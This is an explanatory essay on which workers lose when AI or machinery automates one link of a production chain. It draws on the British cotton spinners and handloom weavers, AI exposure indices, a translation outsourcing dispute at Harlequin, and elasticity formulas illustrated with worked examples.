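# Which production chains leave workers exposed when AI automates a single link

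## Production chains, links and displacement

Most goods and services require a series of interdependent steps, usually done by different people. When a machine takes over one step, workers at the other steps may get more work and better pay, while workers at that step lose their livelihoods. Economists have argued about this since the early nineteenth century, and they often return to the case of British cotton.

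Cotton cloth takes two main steps: spinners turn raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. From the 1770s machines took over the spinning, which made yarn cheap and plentiful and increased the demand for weavers. The weavers, who worked on handlooms at home, had a golden age that lasted until about 1800, and many former spinners took up weaving and benefited too. Then factories brought in power looms, and the handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) compare the two episodes in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. They think the weavers' collapse probably changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book and conceded, in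 a passage that Knowable Magazine quotes, that the same cause could raise a country's net revenue and make its people redundant.

The weavers' craft was much the same in both episodes, but machines took over a different step in each. The question is relevant again because software can now do single steps of office and creative work, such as translating or proofreading a text, and increasingly several steps in a row.

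### The parts of a chain

A production chain is the sequence of steps, called links, that turns inputs into a finished good or service, inside one firm or across several. For a translated novel, an author writes the book, an editor works over the text, a translator puts it into another language, a designer lays out the pages, a printer prints them and a bookshop sells the copies. The author and the translator may work alone at home, and the printer and the bookshop are separate companies, but they all belong to one chain because no reader gets the book until every step is done.

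A task is one activity that a worker performs, and is smaller than a link. Translating is a link, and looking up an idiom, drafting a chapter and discussing the title with the editor are tasks inside it. A job may include tasks from a single link, as a literary translator's mostly does, or from several, as when the owner of a two-person press both edits manuscripts and rings bookshops. Writers use these terms differently. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls the smallest unit a "step" and uses "task" for a run of neighbouring steps that a firm assigns to one worker.

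Links are complements when a product needs them together, so making one cheaper or better raises demand for the others. If printing costs fall, a publisher can afford to publish more foreign novels, and each of them needs a translation. Yarn and weaving were complements in the same way. In the extreme case, the links are needed in fixed proportions. A French edition needs one translation and one layout, and a second layout does nothing for an untranslated book.

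The bottleneck is the link that limits total output once the others have become cheap. If software laid out pages for nothing and shops printed copies on demand, a publisher's list could still grow no faster than its editors could read manuscripts. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls such steps "weak links" and gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people must still decide which matrix to invert. Bottlenecks also move, as they did in cotton. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that the first important improvements there were to the handloom. These raised the demand for yarn, which encouraged inventors to build spinning machines, and those machines then produced more yarn than the existing weavers could use.

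Displacement is the loss of work or pay by people whose tasks a machine takes over. The definition includes pay because some workers keep their occupation but earn less, such as a translator who used to translate novels and now corrects machine output at a lower rate. Counting workers would also have missed the harm to handloom weavers, whose number kept rising until 1820 while their earnings collapsed.

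### Exposure, and why it is not displacement

Most studies of AI and work start from a different quantity, exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up or perform. The usual measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and the model GPT-4 judged some 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, on whether access to a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half at the same quality. A task counts in full if a chatbot alone could do that, by half if it would take additional software, and otherwise not at all.

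On this measure, human raters scored interpreters and translators at 82.4 per cent and writers and authors at 82.5. Yet a publisher who buys a machine translation still needs a novel to translate, and cheap translation could bring the author more foreign editions without bringing the translator any work. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for economic impact that does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them.

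Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the index with seven newer models and stated the point more flatly. Exposure, they write, "is not displacement, realized adoption, or a forecast of wages." They also showed how much the results depend on the half weight. A proofreader might spend half the week on tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up enough, and the other half on tasks that would need software nobody has yet built. The proofreader's score is 50, 75 or 100 per cent, depending on whether the second group of tasks counts for nothing, for half or in full, and data cannot settle which weight to use. Compared with the 2023 index, their version adjusted to observed AI use counts fewer exposed workers at the half weight, but more when only the tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up are counted.

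An average also ignores the order of the tasks. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist whose work has five steps: define the question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft the report and present it. If AI can do the middle three, the data scientist can hand them over together and check only the finished report. If AI can instead do the question, the analysis and the presentation, but not the steps between, each needs its own check and much of the saving is lost. Exposure is 60 per cent in both cases. In their data, among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those with scattered exposed steps used AI for fewer of them. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) raises the same objection to averaging, and Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a post about forecasting jobs from task data, calls an exposure measure "a starting point". That seems right, since the effects of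 AI also depend on how the tasks and links fit together.

### Three events that go by the name of automation

A tool may speed up the worker at a link, as when a translator drafts with software and the publisher still pays the translator for the translation. A machine may instead replace that worker. The publisher then gets the translation from software, while the editor, designer and printer carry on as before, perhaps with more books to work on. Software may also take over the whole chain, writing, editing, translating and laying out the novel and selling it as a file, which leaves no workers at neighbouring links who could gain.

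In the cotton trade, some machines sped up workers and others replaced them. Acemoglu and Johnson quote Chapman, a historian of the industry, who wrote in 1904 that the spinning jenny, a small machine that people could use at home, "simply multiplied human hands", whereas the water-frame, which stood in factories, "was a substitute for human skill". Ricardo described the extreme case for a whole economy in a letter of 1821, writing that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, nobody would want labour. When software takes over every link of a single chain, its workers can still look for jobs in other chains, but they can no longer move to the next link of their own, as spinners did when they became weavers.

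AI may displace workers even when it only speeds up their work. If twenty translators each become twice as fast and their publisher wants no more books than before, there is only enough work for ten of them.

In practice people disagree about whether AI is replacing workers or serving as a tool for them. In December 2025 the French literary translators' association, ATLF (2025), and a collective of translators announced that the romance publisher Harlequin was ending its work with several dozen regular translators. They said an outside agency, Fluent Planet, would run the novels through translation software and hire freelancers to correct the result. HarperCollins France, which owns the imprint, told Publishers Weekly (2026) that it was "conducting tests" with an agency whose experienced translators use AI for part of their work, and that no Harlequin collection had been translated by machine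 alone.

Both sides have an interest in their choice of words, but the two descriptions can be true together. A person still works at the translation link, with software, so from the publisher's side the link has a faster worker. But that person is often not the one who held the contract before, and the job has shrunk from translating a novel to correcting a translation. Demirer and colleagues call a step manual if a person does it unaided, augmented if AI does it and a person checks the output, and automated if the output goes into the next step unchecked. Harlequin's corrected translations are augmented on that definition, even though translators lost their contracts. These categories show whether a person remains at a link, but not whether the same person keeps the work at the same pay.

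### The standard account and what an average hides

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three effects of new technology on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers demand because machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises it because the product becomes cheaper to make, so producers may sell more and hire for the remaining tasks, and customers may spend what they save on other things. The reinstatement effect also raises it because new technology creates tasks that people do better than machines, as power looms created repair work. These effects do not necessarily balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment in the three decades before they wrote to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates,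 and evidence* (2025) describes this task-based approach as the anchor of current research on AI and employment.

The three effects can be added up across an economy, but they fall on different people. Suppose a publishing industry employs 1,000 people, 50 of them translators. Software takes over translation, foreign novels become cheaper to publish, and publishers hire 60 more editors, designers and sales staff. Total employment rises by one per cent, but all 50 translators are out of work.

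Timing makes this worse, since new work tends to arrive after the old work has gone. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. That is a large amount of reinstatement, but it took most of a century. In their own model, an AI improvement that spreads over seven years lowers paid hours by about a quarter of one per cent, and hours recover after about seven years. The same total loss is mild if everyone works slightly less but severe if it all falls on a single trade. Their payroll data up to the first quarter of 2026 show no difference between more and less exposed industries, which they note fits their model but would equally fit AI having had no effect on payrolls yet.

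Britain had no mass unemployment in the weavers' time, and output and jobs grew in many trades. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, though, new kinds of task did not become widespread until after about 1850. A weaver who was thirty when wages began to fall, around 1800, would have been about eighty by then.

Who loses when a machine takes over one link in a production chain may depend on several conditions, all of which vary between chains. One is how easily more of one link can make up for less of another. An e-book can replace a printed copy, for example, but a good layout cannot make up for a missing translation. Two others are the automated link's share of the product's cost and how much more people buy when the price falls. It may also matter whether automation spreads to the next link, such as from translating to editing, whether a worker's job covers only the automated link or several,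 and whether displaced workers can find other work that pays about as well.

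## The cotton chain: hand spinners, handloom weavers and the power loom

Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours, about twenty years of full-time work for one person. Samuel Crompton's mule, a spinning machine of around 1780, cut this to 2,000 hours. A mule with a hundred spindles cut it to 1,000 around 1790, and by about 1795 power-assisted mules needed only 300. Weaving, the next link in the chain, had no comparable machine, so the additional yarn created more work for weavers.

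### Cheap yarn and the weavers' good years

The number of cotton handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806 and about 240,000 in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson take these figures and the spinning hours from earlier historians. Drawing on Duncan Bythell's 1969 history of the handloom weavers, they describe a trade that people could learn easily, practise at home and enter with little money. Cotton grew from about 1 per cent of British national income in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent in 1811–13, and by 1814–16 it made up 42 per cent of British exports by value.

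Chapman's *Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904) collects descriptions of the boom. William Radcliffe, a weaver who became a manufacturer, remembered people cutting windows into the walls of barns and cart-houses to make room for looms. Lancashire's wool and linen trades shrank as cotton drew their workers away. A witness told a parliamentary committee in 1834 that around 1793 weavers of muslin, a fine light cloth, "brought home their work in top boots and ruffled shirts".

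Weavers of coarse cloth did much worse, even at the height of the boom. In August 1793 an Oldham diarist named Rowbottom wrote that the weavers of fustian, a heavy cotton cloth, could hardly earn the necessaries of life. Chapman explains that buyers were turning to finer cloth, people who failed at fine weaving fell back on coarse, and coarse weaving took no special skill. Power looms were not the cause, since hardly any were running yet.

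### What weavers earned, and how historians know

Most figures for weavers' pay go back to George Henry Wood, who in 1910 compiled a yearly series of weekly earnings from 1806 to 1862. Between 1806 and 1820, a handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence (one pound) to 99, while a cotton factory worker's rose from 121 to 124. Weavers went from earning about twice as much as factory workers to earning about a fifth less.

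The table shows Wood's figures for workers and pay, as Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce them, alongside the power loom counts from *Lancashire Cotton Industry*.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers | Power looms | Handloom weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | no count | 240 pence |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | no figure |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | about 14,000 | 99 pence |
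| 1830 | 240,000 (1831) | 56,000 (1831) | 55,500 (1829) | 75 pence |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 | no figure |

Acemoglu and Johnson also estimate that real pay fell to about a quarter of its golden-age peak. That fraction is less certain than the halving after 1806 because Wood's series starts after the best years. Comparisons with the peak must rely on scattered earlier figures, such as 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week, and the historian E. H. Hunt treats 40 shillings as the top of the range.

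Wood's series has its own weaknesses. Merchants paid weavers by the piece, and the piece rates survive, but output varied widely between weavers, so a weekly figure rests partly on a guess about how much a typical weaver wove. Bythell thought weavers worked harder as rates fell, and the economic historian William Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, describes them working longer to make up the lost income, which added to the cloth on the market. By the 1830s the general impression was that they worked fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week. If so, hourly pay fell even further than weekly earnings.

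Much of the testimony also comes from people arguing for a cause. Parliament held its 1835 inquiry because weavers had petitioned for help, and Bythell warned that they may have exaggerated. But J. L. and Barbara Hammond, in their 1919 history of skilled workers, found the same decline in accounts by people with no sympathy for the weavers. According to *Lancashire Cotton Industry*, the commissioners who took up the subject from 1839 were more critical but still confirmed the darkest description. They also found that distress was uneven. Weavers whose work required unusual skill, or both skill and strength, still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, while the worst paid sometimes earned 5 or 6.

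The head counts may be the weakest part of the evidence. Wood's table gives 240,000 handloom weavers for every year it lists from 1820 to 1831, which looks like a single estimate carried forward. Another count gives 250,000 for 1834, when Wood's figures imply about 200,000.

Historians also disagree about the cost of living. Gregory Clark's price index implies that British real wages rose by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851, while Robert Allen's implies only 25 per cent. They differ most on the price of bread, which Clark inferred from the price of wheat because he believed that loaves had got worse. Allen used recorded prices for a standard loaf defined by law. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index. The choice affects whether British workers in general appear to have gained from the Industrial Revolution, but it makes little difference for the weavers, whose money wages fell by three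 fifths in fourteen years.

Allen has also measured weavers' pay by a different route. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, started from the price of cloth and worked out what was left for the weaver:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of its yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

He applied this to printer's cloth, a standard cotton sold in pieces of 29 yards, and estimated that a good male weaver made about two pieces in a five-day week. The results broadly agree with the wage records. In 1768 a weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. Weavers of coarse cloth did well around 1780, but by the late 1780s their earnings were back near a labourer's. From the late 1790s weavers earned clearly more than labourers for about twenty years, but their position worsened after 1815. Acemoglu and Johnson place the golden age between about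 1780 and 1800, while Allen places it between 1793 and 1814. The kind of cloth probably accounts for some of this difference, since the piece rate for muslin at Bolton was already falling after 1800.

### How much of the fall the power loom explains

Handloom weavers' pay fell sharply while Britain still had few power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson put average pay across the cotton industry at 150 pence in 1815. Factory hands earned about 120, so handloom weavers must have earned roughly 165. On these figures, handloom pay fell by about 75 pence between 1806 and 1815 and by another 66 between 1815 and 1820. In 1813, when the first fall was nearly complete, Britain had 2,400 power looms and some 3,000 factory weavers. Living costs were also rising towards a peak around 1815, so the early fall was steeper in real terms. These dates fit badly with the common short account, found in the MIT Shaping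 the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), that the power loom spread through Britain between 1800 and 1820 and weavers' wages collapsed "as a result".

Chapman, using other records, reached a similar chronology. He put the fall at roughly 30 to 50 per cent in the fifteen years before 1815, and thought that competition from the power loom was not serious before 1812 at the earliest, and in many places not until much later. Weavers were already protesting in 1808, when they tried to get Parliament to fix a minimum wage, and in 1813, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, 10,000 of them went on strike. Cunningham says that machinery cannot have caused the distress of that time, because the power loom was still at an early stage.

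The power looms of 1820 could not have woven much either. Allen reckons that a good handweaver averaged 65 passes of the shuttle a minute, allowing for stoppages. The first commercially successful power loom, William Horrocks's design of 1803, averaged 35, and improved versions had only reached about 65 by 1820. Factories gained by running their looms for 12 to 14 hours a day and by giving two looms to one worker, usually a woman on lower pay. If they ran six days a week, the 14,150 looms of 1820 did the work of at most 25,000 good handweavers, or about a tenth of the trade. The equivalent share for 1813 is about 2 per cent. Many handweavers were slower than 65 passes a minute, so the true shares were probably somewhat higher.

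Other writers give the machine a much larger advantage. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* puts one power loom's output above that of 10 to 20 handweavers, which is impossible for these years if Allen's speeds are right. The historian David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought the power loom was hardly faster than a handweaver in the first decade of the nineteenth century and up to seven and a half times as productive by the mid-1820s. At Landes's later ratio, the power looms of 1820 would have matched about 106,000 handweavers, but that ratio describes better looms than most factories had in 1820.

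A new machine that is much cheaper to run can lower prices while its share of output is still small, but the early power loom apparently was not much cheaper. In an 1819 paper on the cotton trade, quoted by Chapman, Kennedy thought it "still problematical" whether the labour saved made up for the cost of the power and machinery. Cunningham thought that low weaving rates delayed the loom's arrival, while Allen argues that the high rates of the good years had made it worth developing. Both may be right, for different years. On this evidence, the power loom explains almost none of the fall before 1815 and probably a small part of the fall from 1815 to 1820.

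Easy entry into the trade explains more of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of weavers grew by 30 per cent while their pay fell by 59 per cent. This suggests that people were joining faster than the demand for handwoven cloth was growing. If machines had been taking the weavers' work, their numbers should have stopped growing. Cunningham writes that high pay had drawn farm labourers into weaving, so that farmers had to raise wages to keep their men. Weavers' children were joining too. E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, wrote of homes where adolescents worked a second or third loom.

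Small masters made the crowding worse. A witness told the 1834 committee that anyone with a winding machine, a warping mill and credit for some yarn could set up as an employer. Many of these men went to the Manchester Exchange three times a week and took any price offered to avoid being left with unsold cloth. Weavers had gained from cheap yarn because they were scarce, but their good pay drew in enough new weavers to end the scarcity.

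The end of the Napoleonic Wars seems to account for the sudden part of the fall in weavers' earnings. Easy entry does not explain the timing, because the trade had been just as open in 1790, and for years demand for weavers had outrun the supply. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 34 in 1815, 27 in 1816 and 23 in 1820. Nearly nine tenths of that loss came in the first two years, while there were still few power looms. The industry supplied two fifths of the country's exports, so it was bound to suffer when foreign trade was disturbed.

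Chapman did not accept the war as a sufficient explanation, because it affected every industry and the weavers' depression deepened after it ended. This is a fair objection to the war as the only cause. It is weaker if the trade already had too many workers when peace came, since workers in that position cannot hold out for better pay when demand drops. The commissioners found that the largest pay cuts after 1815 came in 1816, 1817, 1826 and 1829. This pattern suggests that weavers' pay fell in sharp cuts that they never recovered, rather than through a gradual loss of work to machines.

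Allen says that the fall in the price of cloth drove weavers down to bare subsistence, but this is only half an explanation, because the fall itself needs a cause. Between 1800 and 1814 a piece of printer's cloth sold on average for 279 pence, of which 189 went on yarn, so the weaver and the manufacturer shared about 90. By Allen's formula, if the price of cloth dropped by a tenth and nothing else changed, a weaver making two pieces a week would lose nearly 60 pence. But the formula also works in the other direction. If weavers accept less because there are too many of them, competing manufacturers will sell the cloth for less. Yarn was also getting cheaper, which lowered the price of cloth without hurting weavers.

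The power loom mattered far more after 1820. The number of factory weavers tripled from 15,000 in 1823 to 45,000 in 1824, and there were 100,000 power looms by 1833. Rowbottom, the Oldham diarist, wrote in the 1820s that "anything that can be wove on power-looms is wove at factories". Handweavers' pay fell from 99 pence in 1820 to 75 in 1830. That drop was only about a seventh of the total fall since 1806, so it is hard to agree with Hunt that mechanisation after 1820 "most decisively forced down wages".

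The power loom's larger effect was to prevent weavers' pay from recovering. British imports of raw cotton rose from 152 million pounds in 1820 to 264 million in 1830. A similar boom had raised weavers' pay in the 1790s, but this time most of the extra weaving went to the factories, where the first workers at the new looms were nearly all women, helped by children. The number of handloom weavers stayed level while their pay kept falling. Their numbers then fell from 188,000 in 1835 to 53,000 in 1847 and 3,000 in 1862.

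The decline of handloom weaving varied by place. An inquiry around 1840 heard that comparatively few cotton handlooms had gone out of use, because the trade had expanded so much. Wood's figures, which show 135,000 weavers left in 1839, contradict that for the country as a whole, but it was true of some places. Bolton, which made finer goods, had 7,000 to 8,000 handloom weavers in 1834 and only 733 workers at power looms. The handweavers who remained had few better options, because for most of the period the factories were not hiring enough people to employ them.

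### The hand spinners

Historians disagree about whether the hand spinners found other work. The Hammonds noted that workers stopped attacking spinning machinery after riots in 1779. They explained this by saying that growing trade soon absorbed anyone whom a machine displaced, and that weaving had work for any surplus labour from spinning. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this, and their contrast between spinning and weaving depends on it. Allen disagrees, writing that factory spinning created the first large-scale technological unemployment, and that the weaving boom revived cottage work for men, while the hand spinners had been women.

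The employment figures support Allen. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article, Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the population, spun by hand in Britain around 1770. Nearly all were women, and the rest were children. In 1820 the whole cotton industry, including spinning mills, weaving factories and handlooms, employed about 366,000 people on Wood's figures. Even if former spinners and their children had held all of these jobs, about half the lost places would not have been replaced. Many spinners worked only part of the year, so there were fewer full-time jobs than spinners. But Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, allow for that and still estimate that more than 500,000 full-time spinners may have been needed by 1750.

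Most hand spinners also belonged to a different production chain, because cotton was a small industry in 1770 and wool employed far more spinners. Machines took over cotton spinning first and wool and flax later. A woman who spun wool in a Suffolk village lost her work to the same kind of machine as a Lancashire cotton spinner, but cheap cotton yarn created no looms in her village. Humphries and Schneider describe mismatches between the old work and the new in place, skill and family, as well as in number. Hand spinning had gone on almost everywhere in Britain, but the new mills at first stood beside rivers in a few districts. Many mills had trouble recruiting families, so they took orphans from the poorhouses as apprentices. The extra handloom weaving went mainly to men in the new textile districts of the North.

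What happened in the villages is harder to establish, because Britain kept no unemployment statistics. Schneider compared what observers recorded at three dates. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young found spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information, and women could find work almost everywhere. In 1797 Frederick Eden, who investigated the poor, still found only a handful of places with little or only seasonal work. In 1834 the Poor Law Commission, which was preparing a reform of poor relief, received answers from 1,563 parishes. Of these, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 per cent reported seasonal work (the two groups overlap) and 14 per cent reported no work at all.

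Schneider then looked only at places that appear both in Young's books and in the answers of 1834. Spinning had gone on in more than 40 per cent of these places around 1770, but none of their 1834 answers mentioned it. The 1834 answers described little or irregular work for women in half of the places, compared with only one place earlier. This is better evidence than the national totals because it follows the same places over time.

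Comparing the two surveys still cannot show that spinning machines caused all of the loss. The surveys are sixty years apart, and Humphries and Schneider note that arable farms were hiring fewer women and children over the same period. Eden's report also complicates the link, since he found little trouble almost thirty years after the first machines, most likely because wool and flax spinning mechanised more slowly than cotton. An earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the effects on households from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s, which fits a loss that spread from one fibre and district to another.

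A number of parishes told the commissioners that their women had lost spinning work, though the commissioners had not asked about spinning. Their answers make it hard to believe, as some scholars have argued, that women left paid work by choice because they preferred housework or leisure. William Cobbett, the radical journalist, heard of the same loss in the 1820s at Whitington in Gloucestershire, where the women had once spun yarn for the blanket makers of Witney. Losing a second income was serious for families on a farm labourer's wage, and Humphries and Schneider connect it with the steep rise in spending on poor relief. *The Industrial Revolution* had already called the failure of spinning a "more widely diffused and serious evil" than the weavers' distress.

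How much the spinners had earned is a separate dispute. Humphries and Schneider's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019) rejects Allen's view that high spinning wages explain why Britain mechanised first, and Allen defends it in *Spinning their wheels* (2020). Neither side disputes that the jobs disappeared.

The Hammonds' evidence that displaced spinners found other work is that the riots stopped. That is a reasonable inference in Lancashire, where cotton weaving was booming and many former spinners took it up. Elsewhere, women who spun at home in scattered farming villages were unlikely to riot against a mill in another county, so the absence of riots is little evidence that they had found work. Factories did not later replace the lost spinning work. In the 1851 census, the factory jobs that the new machines had directly created employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and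 more than half of those workers were men and boys.

### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo saw part of this happen and changed his mind about machinery. In 1817 John Barton, a writer on the condition of labourers, told him that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo replied in May that no new machine "entirely supersedes the use of the labor of man". Acemoglu and Johnson think that events persuaded him, since he had already rejected Barton's argument. In 1819 he entered Parliament and joined a committee on poor relief. That August, soldiers broke up a meeting for political reform in Manchester, which drew perhaps 60,000 people and owed much to the weavers' discontent. Ricardo set out his new view in a chapter on machinery in 1821.

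Nobody has identified when Ricardo changed his view. Joel Mokyr and colleagues read his chapter on machinery more mildly, as allowing that higher productivity would eventually raise saving and the demand for labour. If the weavers did persuade Ricardo, his conclusion was sound but the example was doubtful, because in 1820 there were about seventeen handlooms for every power loom and most of the fall in weavers' pay had other causes. The hand spinners would have been a better example of machinery making people redundant.

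## How a cheaper link affects the workers in it and in the others

Machine spinning created work for cotton weavers for about twenty years, but the power loom later did little for the people who worked in spinning. Three numbers account for much of the difference between such cases: the automated link's share of the product's cost (s), how strongly sales respond to a lower price (the price elasticity of demand, ε), and how easily more of one link can make up for less of another (the elasticity of substitution, σ). The calculation that connects them grew out of work by Alfred Marshall in the late nineteenth century and John Hicks in 1932. Its simplest form assumes that wages do not change and that competing producers pass every saving on to their customers.

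### Links in fixed proportions

A hypothetical publisher of translated guidebooks has no costs except wages. Every guidebook needs one translation, one edit and one layout, so σ is zero. New software lets each translator do g per cent more work for the same pay, where g is small.

Translation then costs g per cent less. It makes up a fraction s of the cost of a guidebook, so the price of the book falls by s × g per cent, and sales rise by ε times that. Editors and designers have that much more work, so the publisher needs that many more of them:

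change in employment at the other links = sεg

The translators have the same percentage of extra work, but each of them now gets through g per cent more:

change in employment at the automated link = sεg − g = (sε − 1)g

If translation is 40 per cent of the cost, ε is 1.5 and translators' productivity rises by 1 per cent, the price falls by 0.4 per cent and sales rise by 0.6 per cent. Employment rises by 0.6 per cent at the other links and falls by 0.4 per cent among translators.

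When links are used in fixed proportions, the other workers gain whenever a lower price sells more books. The translators keep all their jobs only if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is at least 1/s, where s is their link's share of the cost. A 1 per cent price cut would therefore have to raise sales by at least 2.5 per cent if the link makes up 40 per cent of the cost, and by at least 10 per cent if it makes up 10 per cent.

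### A chain of 100 workers

The formulas are exact only for small gains, so for a large gain, calculating the new price directly is better. Suppose the publisher employs 100 people at equal pay, 40 of them translators, and software doubles each translator's output. A guidebook that used to cost 100 now costs 80, with 20 for translation and 60 for everything else.

With ε at 1.5, a price of 80 raises sales by 40 per cent (0.8 to the power −1.5 is about 1.40). The old number of books would need 20 translators, but 40 per cent more books need 28. The other links grow from 60 workers to 84. With ε at 0.5, sales rise by only 12 per cent, and the chain needs about 22 translators and 67 workers in the other links.

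The chain has 112 workers in total when ε is 1.5 and 89 when it is 0.5. Since wages are the only cost and everyone earns the same, the number of workers is proportional to total customer spending, which a price cut raises only when ε is above one. For small gains, total employment changes by s(ε − 1)g. With ε at 1.5, the chain gains 12 jobs overall, although 12 of its 40 translators lose theirs.

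The table shows how many workers remain at the automated link and at the other links, first for the 40-worker link and then for one with 10 workers out of 100.

| Automated link | Effect of the software | New price | Link and others, ε = 0.5 | Link and others, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 workers | doubles output per worker | 80 | 22 and 67 | 28 and 84 |
| 40 workers | does all the work at negligible cost | 60 | 0 and 77 | 0 and 129 |
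| 10 workers | doubles output per worker | 95 | 5 and 92 | 5 and 97 |
| 10 workers | does all the work at negligible cost | 90 | 0 and 95 | 0 and 105 |

The small link loses fewer jobs, but each worker in it is more likely to lose their job. With ε at 1.5, doubling productivity removes 30 per cent of the jobs at the 40-worker link and 46 per cent at the 10-worker link. Cheaper work at a small link hardly changes the price of the product, so it brings in few extra customers to make up for the hours saved.

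A fully automated link has no jobs left, whatever the demand, but demand still determines how many jobs the other links add. If software does the work of all 40 translators, the other links add 69 jobs when ε is 1.5 but only 17 when it is 0.5. At the lower value, more than half of the translators would have to leave the chain even if editing and layout were open to all of them. Both values are only illustrations, because measured elasticities vary by product.

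### When one link can stand in for another

Producers rarely need links in exactly fixed proportions. If translation became cheap, the publisher might order three drafts of each chapter, choose the best and edit it lightly, using more translation and less editing per book. In "Distribution and Economic Progress", a chapter of his *Theory of Wages* (1932), Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily producers can make such changes. The elasticity, σ, is now usually defined as the percentage by which producers raise their use of one link relative to the others when its relative price falls by 1 per cent.

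When translation gets g per cent cheaper, then, its use relative to the other links rises by σg per cent. This shift happens on top of the growth in sales. Taken alone, it leaves the number of books unchanged, so the extra translation has to balance the reduction elsewhere, and each side counts in proportion to its share of the cost. The publisher therefore uses (1 − s)σg per cent more translation and sσg per cent less of everything else. Adding the growth in sales, and subtracting the translators' own gain in speed, gives the general formulas:

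change in employment at the automated link = [sε + (1 − s)σ − 1]g

change in employment at the other links = s(ε − σ)g

The other workers gain if ε exceeds σ, meaning that cheaper books bring in customers faster than cheap translation replaces editing. The translators lose jobs if sε + (1 − s)σ, the average of ε and σ weighted by the link's share of the cost, s, is below one. When both conditions hold, workers in the automated link lose while those in the rest of the chain gain.

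If translation is only a tenth of the cost, σ has nine tenths of the weight in the weighted average. When the links are strong complements, σ is close to zero, so the average stays far below one unless demand is extremely elastic. With σ at 0.5, workers in the automated link lose while those in the other links gain for any ε between 0.5 and 1.75 if the link makes up 40 per cent of the cost, and between 0.5 and 5.5 if it makes up 10 per cent.

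Labour economists call the weighted average the elasticity of derived demand, meaning how much demand for an input responds to its own price. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, break it down into the same substitution and scale effects. Marshall used the idea to study plasterers' wages. Plastering is a small part of the cost of a house, so plasterers can win a pay rise without much effect on the number of houses built. Hicks worked through the mathematics and found that it is "important to be unimportant", meaning to have a small share of the cost, only when ε is greater than σ. Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, later gave an economic explanation for this condition. When automation makes plasterers faster, their small share of the cost works against them, because cheaper plastering hardly increases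 the number of houses built and there will not be enough work for all of them.

Workers at the other links can lose their jobs if the automated link's output can replace their work. In the 100-worker example, with ε still at 1.5 and σ at 0.5, doubling the translators' productivity leaves about 36 translators and 77 others, compared with 28 and 84 in fixed proportions. With σ at 2, which is greater than ε, cheaper drafts replace much of the editing, so the publisher employs many more translators than before (68) and fewer people at the other links (51).

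*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning within a single occupation. Cheaper tasks expand the occupation when customers respond strongly to price (high ε) and technology is a poor substitute for its workers (low σ). The condition requires only that σ be below ε, so σ can be above one.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates more direct competition between AI and people. AI applicants take positions that people could also hold, in a labour market where hiring and firing take time. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity ε is 1.5, by 0.7 points when it is 4 and by 0.3 points when it is 8, although AI ends up doing about a third of the work in each case. The 100-worker chain, by contrast, gained jobs at an elasticity of 1.5 because its software made translators faster and left editing to people.

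### Why the cheap link's share shrinks

The formulas treat s as fixed, but a large productivity gain changes it. In the fixed-proportions example, translation falls from 40 per cent of spending on a guidebook (40 out of 100) to 25 per cent (20 out of 80) after the doubling. Hicks's general rule is that an input's share of income rises as the input becomes more plentiful only if σ is greater than one. Chirinko and Mallick point out that he nonetheless held the share constant when he derived his formula for derived demand, and that textbooks repeating the formula do the same.

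The table starts with a link that has 40 per cent of the cost and shows its share as its work gets cheaper.

| Cost of a unit of the link's work | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as before | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| a half | 25% | 32% | 40% | 57% |
| a quarter | 14% | 25% | 40% | 73% |
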